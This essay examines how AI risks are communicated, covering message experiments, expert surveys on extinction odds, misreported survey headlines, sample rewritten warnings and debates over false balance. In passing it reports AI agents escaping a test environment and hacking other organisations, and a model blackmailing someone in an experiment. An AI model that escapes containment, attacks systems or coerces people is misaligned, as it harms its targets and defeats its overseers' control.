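An informative message should also include what can be done about the risk and who can do it. Fear appeals work better when they include a statement that the recommended response works, and people who only want to understand a risk need that information too. For example, someone can know that a chatbot sometimes invents facts without knowing whether to ask it about a rash.

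Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested ways of informing 500 American adults about the risks of using chatbots for health information. A comparison group saw only the usual short disclaimer under a chatbot's answers to health questions. The others first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer and why it was bad. Some also read about how the models work. Everyone then rated how much they trusted chatbots for health information and how confident they felt about deciding when to use one.

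The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5 (*d* = −0.45), and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about AI in general. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect. The cards didn't improve confidence about when to use a chatbot, which was 3.85 among people who had read them and 3.97 in the comparison group, a difference small enough to be chance. People who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading about the risks, while people who don't enjoy thinking hard felt less confident.

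Lower trust was probably an improvement for many participants, since the people in the comparison group who understood language models least had trusted them most. But the experiment didn't check anyone's decisions, and feeling confident doesn't show that people chose well. The cards also made people more cautious about medical questions but didn't change their preference for a chatbot over a search engine as a companion. People apparently thought the risks applied more to some uses than others, which is sensible, although companionship has its own risks.

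Identifying who can act is harder for the larger dangers of AI. A reader can decide not to ask a chatbot about medication, but only governments can require a company to test a model before releasing it. An informative message would explain this and name the government body with that power.

### Why AI is a hard case

A doctor can estimate the risk of an operation from the records of earlier patients. Nobody has records of earlier superintelligences. Suppose someone treats each of the four years since ChatGPT's release as a trial that humanity survived. At the usual 95% confidence level, those four years would rule out only an annual chance of extinction above

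1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

Even this very weak conclusion assumes that the models of 2022 were as dangerous as those of 2026.

Any percentage for extinction from AI is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly someone expects it given what they know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, distinguish uncertainty that comes from chance, as in roulette, from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. Predictions about AI involve both. Nobody knows in enough detail how the technology works, and even someone who did couldn't be sure how companies and governments would behave.

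A degree of belief can still be useful. Weather forecasters' probabilities also involve judgement, but people can check them, because it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A single forecast of extinction is almost impossible to check, because nobody could check it after an extinction, and survival would barely favour a low estimate over a high one. If one researcher says there is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and another says 0.1%, survival is only 0.999/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as likely on the second view as on the first.

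Forecasters can at least say exactly what they are predicting. In October 2005, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and two colleagues asked experts how likely it was that the bird flu virus H5N1 would begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. Their definition required the virus to pass through at least two generations of human infection. The answers were opinions, but they were all about the same event, and everyone could later see that it hadn't happened. A warning that AI "could kill us all" doesn't give a probability or a way to tell whether the speaker was wrong.

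The experts also disagree, and discussion doesn't seem to help much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts on various global risks and superforecasters, and paid them to persuade one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about the other risks, and that few people changed their minds. The median expert on AI put the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group can simply be taken as the authority, because the superforecasters' record covers questions about the next year or two, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI.

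Members of the public are even less consistent. The institute also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate was 2% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, it gave the same group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. A journalist could honestly report either number as what educated Americans think. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post from the institute, people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until somebody asks about them, and then treat them as much larger than they are.

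Finally, the facts about AI change quickly. For example, METR's judgement that the risk was low applied only to the models of July 2026. Unlike a leaflet about smoking, which stays accurate for decades, a statement about AI needs a date and the names of the models it covers.

### How other fields report what they can't measure

Climate scientists face a similar problem with ice sheets. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that seas would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres couldn't be ruled out because of "deep uncertainty" about how ice sheets behave. Uncertainty is deep when experts can't agree on how a system works or on the probabilities of its outcomes. The IPCC told readers how large the rise might be and why nobody could estimate its probability, so people planning a coastal nuclear power station could take it into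 account.

The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding, based on how much evidence there is and how well that evidence agrees, separately from how likely it thinks an outcome is. American intelligence agencies separate the two as well, and instruct analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. The distinction would help with AI. A legislator learns much more from an expert who says "I think there is a 10% chance. I have very little confidence in that number" than from one who says only "10%".

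Politicians sometimes want food regulators to tell them only whether something is safe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* suggests agreeing beforehand on how certain scientists must be before they call something safe, so that they can then give a plain yes or no. For AI, governments would have to decide what chance of catastrophe they could accept before companies tell them that a model is safe. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* says researchers still need to find out how to explain subjective probabilities to laypeople. AI campaigners most need guidance on this point, because their warnings depend heavily on such probabilities.

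Some kinds of uncertainty seem easier for the public to accept than others. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* describes a study in which Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and their colleagues gave Americans a prediction from climate scientists about sea levels, with or without a best and a worst case. Giving both cases increased trust in the scientists. The gain disappeared when the message added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

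In a review of research on communicating uncertainty, Gustafson and Rice (2020) found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects. This is a problem for honest writers about AI, who mostly have to report disagreement and uncertainties that nobody can quantify. Reporting these is still better than inventing a range, but nobody should promise campaigners that candour will make people trust them more.

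### Tests on messages about AI

A consensus message tells people what share of experts agree on something. According to the gateway belief model, learning this changes what people believe about the subject, which in turn changes how they feel and what they support. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published in February 2026, reports two preregistered experiments using consensus messages about AI's benefits to society. The messages made people think that scientists agreed more. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness.

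These effects are indirect, meaning that the researchers traced them through a chain of changes, and they can exist even if the message makes little difference to overall support. Hope was the more important link among people who thought scientists could work together effectively, while beliefs were more important among those who didn't.

The experiments don't show whether a consensus message would work as a warning, but climate research suggests it would mainly correct people's ideas about what experts think. In a test with 10,527 people in 27 countries, the standard message on climate change corrected those ideas fairly well (*d* = 0.47), but it had very small effects on belief and worry and didn't directly increase support for public action. People with strong political loyalties may also resist such messages, which matters more now that American liberals and conservatives have begun to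 differ in how much they worry about AI.

A more basic problem with a consensus message about extinction is that there is no consensus. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A campaigner could truthfully say that many researchers take the danger seriously.

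The date attached to a risk seems to affect people's concern less than one might expect. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 Americans either nothing or that powerful AI might cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Overall, the messages increased concern about unemployment, but the closer dates generally didn't increase it more than 2060 did. None of the messages changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. Campaigners who give an earlier date for a disaster to get attention may therefore make their message less accurate without making people more concerned. The year 2026 is nearly over, so anyone who believed that date can now see that it was too early for large-scale job losses.

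No published randomised experiment appears to have compared an alarming warning about AI with one that gives both sides and states the uncertainty. Brodeur and colleagues tested hopeful and worrying paragraphs about AI and the environment, but not a paragraph that combined the two. The hopeful paragraphs also reduced support for regulation. Hou and colleagues included alarming articles partly to check that their experiment could detect a change in opinion.

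The Harvard event in March came closer to a two-sided message because the audience also heard counterarguments. Kestin and Soares report that 96% of the people who answered both surveys agreed afterwards that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority. This suggests that people can remain concerned after hearing objections. But most of them had agreed beforehand, and nobody heard the talk without the counterarguments, so the surveys can't be used to isolate the effect of the counterarguments.

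The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to an alarming message, a balanced one or none, then ask them what the sender claimed, how strong the evidence was and who could act on it. They should also ask whether people trusted the message, and check a month later what they remembered. Existing tests of AI messages mostly measure how worried or supportive people are a few minutes after reading.

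### What candour can cost

Informative messages are usually longer. Kerr and colleagues needed 542 words for their balanced text about vaccines, compared with 289 for the persuasive one, and they paid people to read it. Someone scrolling through a phone might read neither, but would be more likely to notice a headline like "Everyone will die". Jacob Coxon's posts would probably have reached fewer people if each had included a range and a note on the quality of the evidence. Writers can partly solve this problem by putting the claim and its main uncertainty in the first sentence or two and the rest behind a link. Gustafson and Rice also cite research showing that news stories include more caveats when the scientific press releases they are based on include them.

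Opponents can also exploit an admission of uncertainty. PreventionWeb quotes Howe on the "merchants of doubt", who tried to reduce concern about global warming by calling the science uncertain. An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation could do the same by quoting safety researchers who admit that they can't measure the risk. Fischhoff recommends describing the weak points of a claim first, because opponents will find them anyway. That is good advice for someone who will have to defend the claim in a hearing, but it helps less against an advertisement that quotes only part of a sentence.

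Writers can make such quotations less misleading by explaining that a catastrophe isn't necessarily unlikely just because its probability is unknown. A company that opposes a safety rule because the evidence is too weak should also admit that the same evidence can't show its product is safe.

Even people who understand this may decide to wait. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* says that researchers haven't systematically studied how admitting a lack of knowledge affects decisions, but it mentions an experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir. Students who didn't yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a holiday than students who knew their result, and some would pay to put off the choice. Waiting made sense for them because their results were due soon. A legislator who waits for certainty about AI may not get it before companies have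 built the systems in question.

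## AI warnings rewritten to inform

A warning should give the odds and a date and name somebody who can act, but fitting all three into a hundred words is hard. Rewriting three well-known warnings shows what a writer gains and loses by trying. The new versions are the author's own illustrations, and nobody has tested them on readers.

### "It could kill us all"

In his most famous sentence, quoted in UW News' *UW researchers respond to recent concerns over AI risk* (2026), Jacob Coxon said that AI's builders "earnestly" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Headlines simplified this into a warning from Coxon himself, as in Welch's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He surely did mean to warn people, but a statement about what developers believe can be true even if the developers are wrong.

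Someone deciding how worried to be would also need to know:

- how many of AI's builders believe this, and how likely they think it is
- what other experts think
- how AI could kill people
- what evidence there is so far
- who could reduce the danger, and how.

On how AI might kill people, Coxon said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that AI's development "doesn't look that different from" the film *Terminator*. The comparison is easy to picture, but the film doesn't explain why a real system would escape control, and people who find the film silly may find the warning silly too.

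The best current estimates come from a panel of 339 experts who answer a survey every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they set up the panel because public arguments about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The table gives the median answers.

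| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Sudden extinction would count as a catastrophe of this kind, so a consistent expert can't think extinction is the more likely of the two. The median estimate for extinction by 2030 should therefore be at most 1%, even if progress is rapid, though the survey can't show how much lower it would be.

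A rewritten warning might read:

> Some people who build AI fear it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%. Many experts give much lower odds. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 0.08% if it is slow. Nobody has measured these odds. Companies can't yet reliably control advanced AI, and this summer some models hacked other organisations. Outside reviewers thought July's models posed a low risk, mainly because their abilities were limited. Congress could require independent tests before companies release stronger models.

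Readers of this version learn that Hubinger is unusually worried and that the experts' answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves. They also learn what Congress could do. But it is less forceful than one man explaining why he gave up his job, and it still doesn't explain how AI could kill anyone. The survey closed before the summer's hacks became public, so the experts might give higher numbers now.

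The same survey suggests that a different warning might be more useful. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, but the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. In earlier polls, the public gave higher odds of extinction than AI researchers did. People may therefore worry too much about extinction and too little about a much likelier disaster. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, similarly thinks that people who blindly believe warnings of extinction will miss economic and social upheaval.

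### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" within one to five years, and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. A student choosing a degree can't tell from this which jobs he meant, whether employers would dismiss people or just stop hiring, or whether "half" refers to today's jobs or to those that would otherwise exist in 2030. She also can't tell how the forecast is turning out, or that he has since become more optimistic.

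Even experts' forecasts about jobs are very sensitive to how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI researchers' estimates of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Other researchers estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their even-chance date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap of nearly seventy years, but suspect that the wording caused much of it. Both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would choose to do with them.

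A version for students might read:

> AI may be making it harder to start some office careers. In June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do many tasks was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations, according to Stanford researchers who studied payroll records. This is mainly because employers are hiring fewer beginners. Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years. The decline so far is much smaller, but AI is improving quickly. If you're choosing a course, you can check recent hiring in the occupation it leads to. Colleges could publish those figures.

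The student now knows what has changed and what she can check. She may still misread the 19% as job losses because the accurate description is so long. A writer with more space could give an example with round numbers.

The bigger drawback is that this version mostly describes the past. A student who starts a degree now will look for work in about 2030, and payroll records can't show what employers will want then. Amodei was at least trying to answer her real question. His forecast would have been more useful if it had been specific enough for people to check whether he was right. He could have said, in hardly more words, "By May 2030, half as many Americans aged 22 to 25 will work in these twenty occupations as in May 2025."

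### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

In 2023 many people heard that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, repeated the claim in a video, a podcast and a newspaper article. According to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, he also posted a picture of a crashed plane with the words "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES".

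The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The research group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. A reader of the 2023 headline would need to know the question, how many people answered it and how AI Impacts chose them. The table compares the relevant questions with those in the 2023 survey, which covered six conferences and journals.

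| Question | 2022: answers | 2022: median (mean) | 2023: answers | 2023: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% (15.7%) | 1,321 | 5% (16.2%) |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 10% (20.5%) | 661 | 10% (19.4%) |
| Chance that AI causes it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 655 | 5% (14.4%) |
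| Chance that advanced AI's long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% (14%) | 2,704 | 5% (9%) |

The headline fits the second question best. The median answer to that question was 10%, so at least half of the 162 people who answered gave 10% or more. The headline also roughly fits the last question, since 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. It doesn't fit the first question, which was the most directly about extinction and had a median answer of only 5%.

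"EVERYONE DIES" misstates all of the survey questions. The first two combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which people could survive, and the last mentioned extinction only as an example. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the risk respondents assigned to extinction itself. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments.

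Extinction from a failure to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so the probability in the second question can't be higher than in the first. Yet its median answer was twice as high. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be noise, since different people answered each question, or that the more detailed story may have seemed more likely because it matched what people already imagined. The same gap appeared in 2023 with far more respondents, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The headline therefore relied on the wording that drew the highest answers.

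### What critics of the headline got wrong

Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false in Techdirt. She emphasised that only 149 people had answered one extinction question and 162 the other, and cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's observation that just 81 people had given a probability of 10% or more. She wrote that it was "quite a stretch" to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers.

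AI Impacts showed each question to a random subset of respondents so that the survey could cover more subjects without taking too long. The low number of answers to the extinction questions led some readers to think, mistakenly, that most respondents had skipped them. Weiss-Blatt's article mentions that only some people received the questions, but still treats the low number of answers as a serious flaw.

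A random subset of 162 people gives a rough but usable estimate. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 percentage points. If AI Impacts had put the question to all 738 respondents, the share giving at least 10% would probably have been somewhere between 42% and 58%. Every opinion poll relies on similar reasoning when it uses a thousand voters to describe a country.

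Weiss-Blatt also wrote that it was no coincidence that the survey hadn't appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. But according to AI Impacts, a journal had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey, and the 2023 survey has since been published too.

Her stronger objections concern who took part and who ran the survey. In 2022, 83% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't respond, and those who did had all published at one of two conferences. AI Impacts also receives money through MIRI. That is a good reason to check for bias, but it doesn't show that there was any.

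The invitation to the 2023 survey described its subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of very advanced AI, so that number can't have come only from people who were already worried about AI.

But some sceptics did stay away. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because many took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them had put the risk at zero, the share giving at least a 10% chance on the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment would fall from between 41% and 51% to between 35% and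 44%, which is still a large share. The calculation can't correct for the much larger group who never opened the survey.

### What later surveys found

A journalist could honestly report from the 2023 survey that researchers had become less worried or that they hadn't, depending on which question the journalist cited. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. On the two direct questions that appeared in both years, the averages hardly moved.

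Others then misreported the new numbers. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% median a mean, although the mean was about three times as high. It also quoted Grace and colleagues' statement that up to 51.4% of respondents had given "greater than" a 10% chance. The researchers must have meant 10% or more, as they wrote elsewhere in the paper, because no more than half of a group can be above its median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, cited the mean of 14.4% as "extinction risk" without mentioning the median or that the figure also covered disempowerment.

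Campaigners can be more careful than neutral writers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a worldwide halt, used the less dramatic figure of 38% and correctly noted that respondents were assuming AI would one day outperform people at every task.

Even professional forecasters can misdescribe what a number measures. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the expert panel, describe how the institute corrected its account of a 23% forecast for rapid AI progress. The institute had first described the figure as the probability that the rapid scenario would happen, but panel members had predicted what share of experts would eventually say that it had happened. These can be very different, because someone who is certain that 23% of experts will say so is also certain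 that most won't.

A more recent survey seems to contradict AI Impacts. Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk and another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, and 7.1% mentioned jobs.

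The London survey shows that few researchers consider extinction their greatest worry, but it didn't ask how likely they thought extinction was, so it doesn't show that they dismiss the risk. A homeowner who worries most about burglary may still think there is a 5% chance of a fire and buy a smoke alarm. AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, puts the London survey's response rate at only 4%.

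Researchers' opinions also have limits as evidence. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Some low estimates of existential risk may therefore come from people who haven't heard the main arguments.

A corrected version of the headline might read:

> In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%. Over 40% put it at 10% or more, and about half did when the question mentioned people failing to control AI. Only 15% of those invited took part, and AI researchers aren't necessarily good forecasters. In a University College London survey published in 2025, 3% of researchers named existential risk as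 their main worry about AI, while 11% named malicious use.

This version is accurate, but hardly anyone would repost it. A writer who needs something shorter could say, "In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad." This is as quick to read as the original claim and mainly drops the word "half", which made the survey sound like a vote by the profession. It leaves out the response rate and the spread of answers, but gets the typical answer and the outcome right.

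### Scientists who try to describe the danger calmly

The International AI Safety Report is the most thorough attempt at a balanced account. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations support it. The second edition, published in February 2026, groups dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society, then describes the evidence for each and where that evidence is most lacking. It doesn't recommend policies, so readers have less reason to suspect that the writers chose their facts to suit a conclusion.

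On extinction, for example, the writers judged that the AI systems of the time couldn't cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also reported that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. On jobs, they found no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for beginners in occupations exposed to AI. Later payroll data showed a similar pattern.

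The report is less helpful to someone who wants to know how large a risk is because, unlike the IPCC, it doesn't give its probability words fixed numerical meanings. "Experts disagree" could mean that estimates range from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 90%. The report also goes out of date quickly. Its reassurance about loss of control came months before AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The report's writers issued two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report couldn't keep up.

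On 21 September 2026, members of the UN's International Scientific Panel on AI criticised how people talk about the dangers of AI. According to the AFP story *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (New Vision, 2026), Joelle Barral answered a question about Coxon by saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said that people had long treated AI risk as either the end of everything or unimportant, and called the truth "far more nuanced".

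The panel's members were giving their own opinions at an event, but the headline could suggest that the panel had dismissed the danger. Barral is also an executive at Google DeepMind, which could benefit from a calmer public. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, wanted people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and to discuss both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. He objected to shouting because "someone else can also shout very loudly". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that in 2023 he had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, so someone who asks for a calmer discussion can evidently still be very worried.

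Five researchers at the University of Washington told UW News how alarming they found the summer's hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, was somewhat alarmed, but blamed companies for building complex, connected systems without standard safeguards and audits. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wondered whether OpenAI was trying to make its systems sound as scary as Anthropic's, but still found the behaviour concerning. Noah Smith, another computer scientist, said the public had heard that "the beast got out of the cage" without learning enough about the cage. He explained that the risk depends on a system's tools, access and safeguards.

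These answers are a good model for short public statements because they are about actual events, and most explain what would make the speaker more or less worried. Readers can also see that experts disagree, and they don't have to choose a side. Chirag Shah, who studies information, said he half agreed with critics who think the companies are using fear as a distraction, and also agreed with Geoffrey Hinton about security threats. But none of the speakers said how likely a much worse incident is, which is probably what frightened readers most wanted to know.

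Journalists had guidance on covering AI before the recent warnings. In 2022 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed more than 50 news articles and published a checklist of eighteen common pitfalls, including exaggeration, unsupported claims about future progress, treating company researchers as neutral and giving performance numbers without their uncertainty. Reporters who followed the checklist would have told readers where the "half of AI researchers" figure came from and what Coxon's former employer stood to gain or lose.

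Most of the eighteen pitfalls lead journalists to overstate what AI can do. That emphasis was sensible in 2022, but forecasters have since mostly underestimated progress. A checklist for 2026 should also cover whether a sceptic's objection is out of date. For example, a journalist who quotes an expert on what AI can't do should say when the expert last checked.

### Equal time for unequal evidence

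A writer who gives every opinion the same space can mislead people as badly as one who gives only one side. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, makes this complaint about *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March. Its director, Daniel Roher, interviews people who expect AI to end humanity, people who expect it to solve most problems, critics of its present harms and the heads of three AI companies. Reviewers praised the film's range, but Weiss-Blatt thinks it gave "disproportionate weight to baseless claims".

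Weiss-Blatt's best examples are specific claims the film left unchallenged. One interviewee said that an Anthropic model had learned to blackmail someone "on its own". She points out that the researchers had put heavy pressure on the model and tried hundreds of prompts before getting that result. Another interviewee said data centres put the public at risk of running out of drinking water. In Maricopa County, Arizona, data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year, while golf courses used 29 billion. The film included several kinds of criticism of AI, but that variety doesn't correct the false statement about water.

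She also objects that viewers didn't learn enough about the speakers. Harris appears to stand between the optimists and the pessimists, but his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for work on messaging about existential risk. Connor Leahy, who appears as a pessimistic expert, has proposed a 20-year pause in AI development. Viewers would probably have wanted to know both facts.

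Her argument is weaker when she compares people instead of claims. She says that putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction, "is not balance". Comparing credentials would not help her if Hinton or Bengio took Yudkowsky's place. False balance also requires evidence that clearly favours one side, as when a programme pairs a climate scientist with someone who denies that the planet is warming. Surveys of AI researchers show no comparable agreement about extinction, so a film that left out everyone who fears it would also misrepresent the field.

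A better rule is to give each claim as much weight as its evidence supports. A film-maker could describe the claim that AI models have hacked other organisations as established, and the claim that companies can't yet reliably prevent such behaviour as well supported. The claim that this will lead to extinction should come with the main objections and the range of expert estimates. This rule would correct the claims about the blackmail experiment and drinking water, since any competent fact-checker could find the problems with them.

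But the rule doesn't settle how much weight to give extinction. Weiss-Blatt thinks the evidence is almost worthless, while Yudkowsky thinks it is strong enough to justify a worldwide halt. Both could sincerely claim to follow the rule and still make very different films.

### When a calm tone understates the danger

The opposite worry is that balanced language makes a grave danger sound routine. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger recalls a White House briefing in which the press secretary couldn't help laughing at a question about whether everyone on Earth might die because of AI. Krueger thought the answer was serious, and asked why more experts weren't speaking up. People who already find a danger absurd may take a calm statement as permission to ignore it.

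Calm officials have misled people before. In 2009, after months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila, an official told residents there was no danger and agreed that they could relax with a glass of wine. Within a week, a much larger earthquake killed more than 300 people. The official's tone was reassuring, but his main fault was denying any danger when scientists couldn't rule out a large earthquake.

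An accurate warning can be terrifying, so a writer can weigh the evidence properly without sounding calm. The day before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the US National Weather Service warned that most of the area around New Orleans would be uninhabitable for weeks, perhaps longer. The alarm was proportionate because forecasters had satellite images of the storm and knew what such winds had done elsewhere.

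For AI, writers can avoid some understatement by describing how bad the outcome would be as clearly as how likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's 1% sounds small. But the world has more than 8 billion people, so the catastrophe in question would kill more than 800 million. In expected deaths, a 1% chance of that is as bad as the certain death of about

0.01 × 800 million = 8 million people.

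At 0.08%, the answer is 640,000. Both numbers are large enough to justify a serious effort to prevent the catastrophe, and a writer can state them calmly. They also rest entirely on opinions that could be badly wrong, and the writer should say so in the same paragraph.

Krueger and Weiss-Blatt could both accept this approach and still disagree about which number to use in the calculation. The panel's experts disagreed more specifically about whether an AI disaster would ever be large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to push governments into protecting people before AI could do that. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, so governments can evidently act quickly. But that order came after the models' release, and it restricted who could use them rather than making them safer.
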